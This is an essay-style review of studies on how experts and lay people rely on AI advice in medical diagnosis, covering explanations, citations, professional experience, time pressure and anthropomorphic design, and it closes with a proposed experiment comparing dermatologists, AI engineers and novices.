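Experiments like this include far more errors than an accurate system would make. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists used a more reliable system. Of 5,264 readings with AI, 9.1% changed from wrong to right and only 0.6% became less accurate. That is good for patients, but it reveals little about whether the pathologists could resist wrong advice, because even someone who accepts every suggestion will rarely go wrong if the suggestions are rarely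 wrong.

Wrong advice can also do harm when it agrees with the expert. *What's the Difference?* (Mentzou et al., 2026) describes research in which an AI recommendation reinforced a pathologist's mistaken estimate of how much of a sample was tumour by matching it. Expertise helps less here, because the pathologist has already used it and reached the wrong answer.

Working conditions also matter, because a busy specialist may know enough to catch an AI's mistake but not take the time to look for it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts relied more on AI under time pressure, although professional experience seemed to reduce their reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort.

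### Explanations and citations

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied lay people and doctors. In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An AI system was right about 10 of the 12 photographs each person saw. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a visual aid or an explanation written by an LLM.

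With an LLM explanation, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 when it was wrong. With only the prediction and confidence, it rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. The explanations still helped on average because the AI was usually right. If the effects stayed the same size, the explanations would improve lay people's accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 61% of the time.

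In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the most likely conditions from photographs. The task was so difficult that, without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. Wrong AI predictions had hardly any effect on their accuracy, which the researchers take as evidence that expertise protects against wrong advice. But wrong advice can lower accuracy only in cases a doctor would otherwise have gotten right, and there were few of those. The lay people started at 69.7%, so their accuracy could fall much further.

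Xu and colleagues therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found that more of them were "deferential". Using the same task makes the comparison fairer, but the researchers counted people as deferential if they were right in some cases where the AI was right and in none where it was wrong. A student who ignored the AI could meet that definition by knowing enough to diagnose some of the cases it got right but none of those it got wrong. So the difference between students and physicians may partly reflect medical knowledge rather than willingness to defer.

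More physicians were also deferential when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis. The increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, with LLM explanations. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced people can treat it as part of the evidence. If so, experts would benefit from forming an opinion before they read the explanation.

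Even specialists can find wrong advice convincing if it seems to have good sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw an LLM's answers with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted the LLM's answer 64% of the time when they had been wrong and it was right, but they also gave up their own correct answer 35% of the time when the LLM was wrong.

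The physicians were much better at telling good advice from bad than the people in the country task, who followed wrong advice almost as readily as right advice. Expertise may not be the only reason, because the physicians could read the sources, while the others saw only an answer.

The LLM's citations also seem to have misled the physicians. When the LLM was wrong, physicians kept a correct answer in 8 of 23 cases if they judged that at least one citation supported the LLM, and in 23 of 25 cases otherwise. But Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which citations seemed convincing, so physicians who had already begun to believe the LLM's answer may have read its sources more generously.

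### When experts reject good advice

Rejecting advice is useful only if the advice is wrong. Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019 that professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. In an experiment that used only wrong advice, the same reluctance would have looked like good judgment.

Experts in medicine can also be reluctant to take advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI recommendation. When the recommendation differed from their first diagnosis, professors accepted it 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior ones. When clinicians accepted the recommendation in these cases, their final diagnosis was correct 96% of the time.

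The professors lost little accuracy by being cautious, though. They rejected the AI's recommendation 26 times and were right in 11 of those cases. If they had accepted it every time, they would have lost those 11 correct diagnoses and gained at most 15, a net gain of at most four in 76 conflicts. The junior residents were right in only eight of their 48 rejections, so the professors, who rejected advice at a higher rate, were also better at choosing when to reject it.

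In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examined images for Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Experts were more likely than non-experts to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after the AI gave correct advice. The evidence is weak (p = 0.042), and it is hard to see why an expert would abandon a right answer that the AI agreed with. But the result suggests that people who change their minds after seeing advice aren't always deferring to it.

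### Practice with the tool

Studies disagree about whether frequent users attribute more mind to AI. Kang's frequent users thought AI consciousness more likely, but a ten-country study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no detectable difference between light and heavy users. The two studies measured different things, since Kang asked about consciousness and the ten-country study compared ratings of humanlikeness. Frequency of use is also a crude measure of practice, because one daily user may ask a chatbot for recipes while another tells it about a divorce.

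*Will you donate money to a chatbot?* found that greater familiarity went with more mindless anthropomorphism. We would expect the opposite if social responses to technology faded as its novelty wore off. Self-selection could explain this correlation too.

Practice should teach people when to distrust a tool only if they find out when it is wrong. People can quickly see whether a chatbot has fixed a spreadsheet formula, but if they ask it whether to confront a colleague, they may never learn whether different advice would have been better. The radiologists in Dratsch's study first practiced with ten suggestions that were all correct. This gave them good evidence that the product was reliable and may have made its later errors harder to resist. Researchers could test this by giving some doctors ten correct suggestions and others a mix of correct and incorrect ones, with immediate feedback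 on which were wrong.

### The missing comparison

None of the studies above varies the same humanlike cue for experts and novices and then measures both mind attribution and reliance. An experiment could do this by giving dermatologists, AI engineers and people with neither expertise the same advice about skin conditions, some of it wrong, from either a warm chatbot or a plain one. If subject knowledge protects people by helping them check advice, dermatologists should reject more of the wrong advice than the others, though warmth might raise their ratings of the chatbot's mind just as much. If knowledge of AI protects people by weakening the cue's effect, warmth should raise the engineers' mind ratings less than other people's, though they may still accept a wrong diagnosis they can't check.

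Xu and colleagues came close to testing this. They gave people with different levels of medical knowledge the same kinds of explanation and measured the effect on their diagnoses. But they did not measure how much of a mind people saw in the AI, so we can't tell whether LLM explanations swayed lay people because of their content, their fluency or a sense that something intelligent had written them.

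Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested the cue more directly by varying the humanlike design of a system that gave financial advice to 1,256 people. They also examined whether knowledge of the subject changed the effect. Their analysis suggests that anthropomorphism increased both cognitive and affective trust, which in turn made people see less risk. But perceived risk can't stand in for what people would do with their money, since the doctors who thought less of AI advice still followed it.
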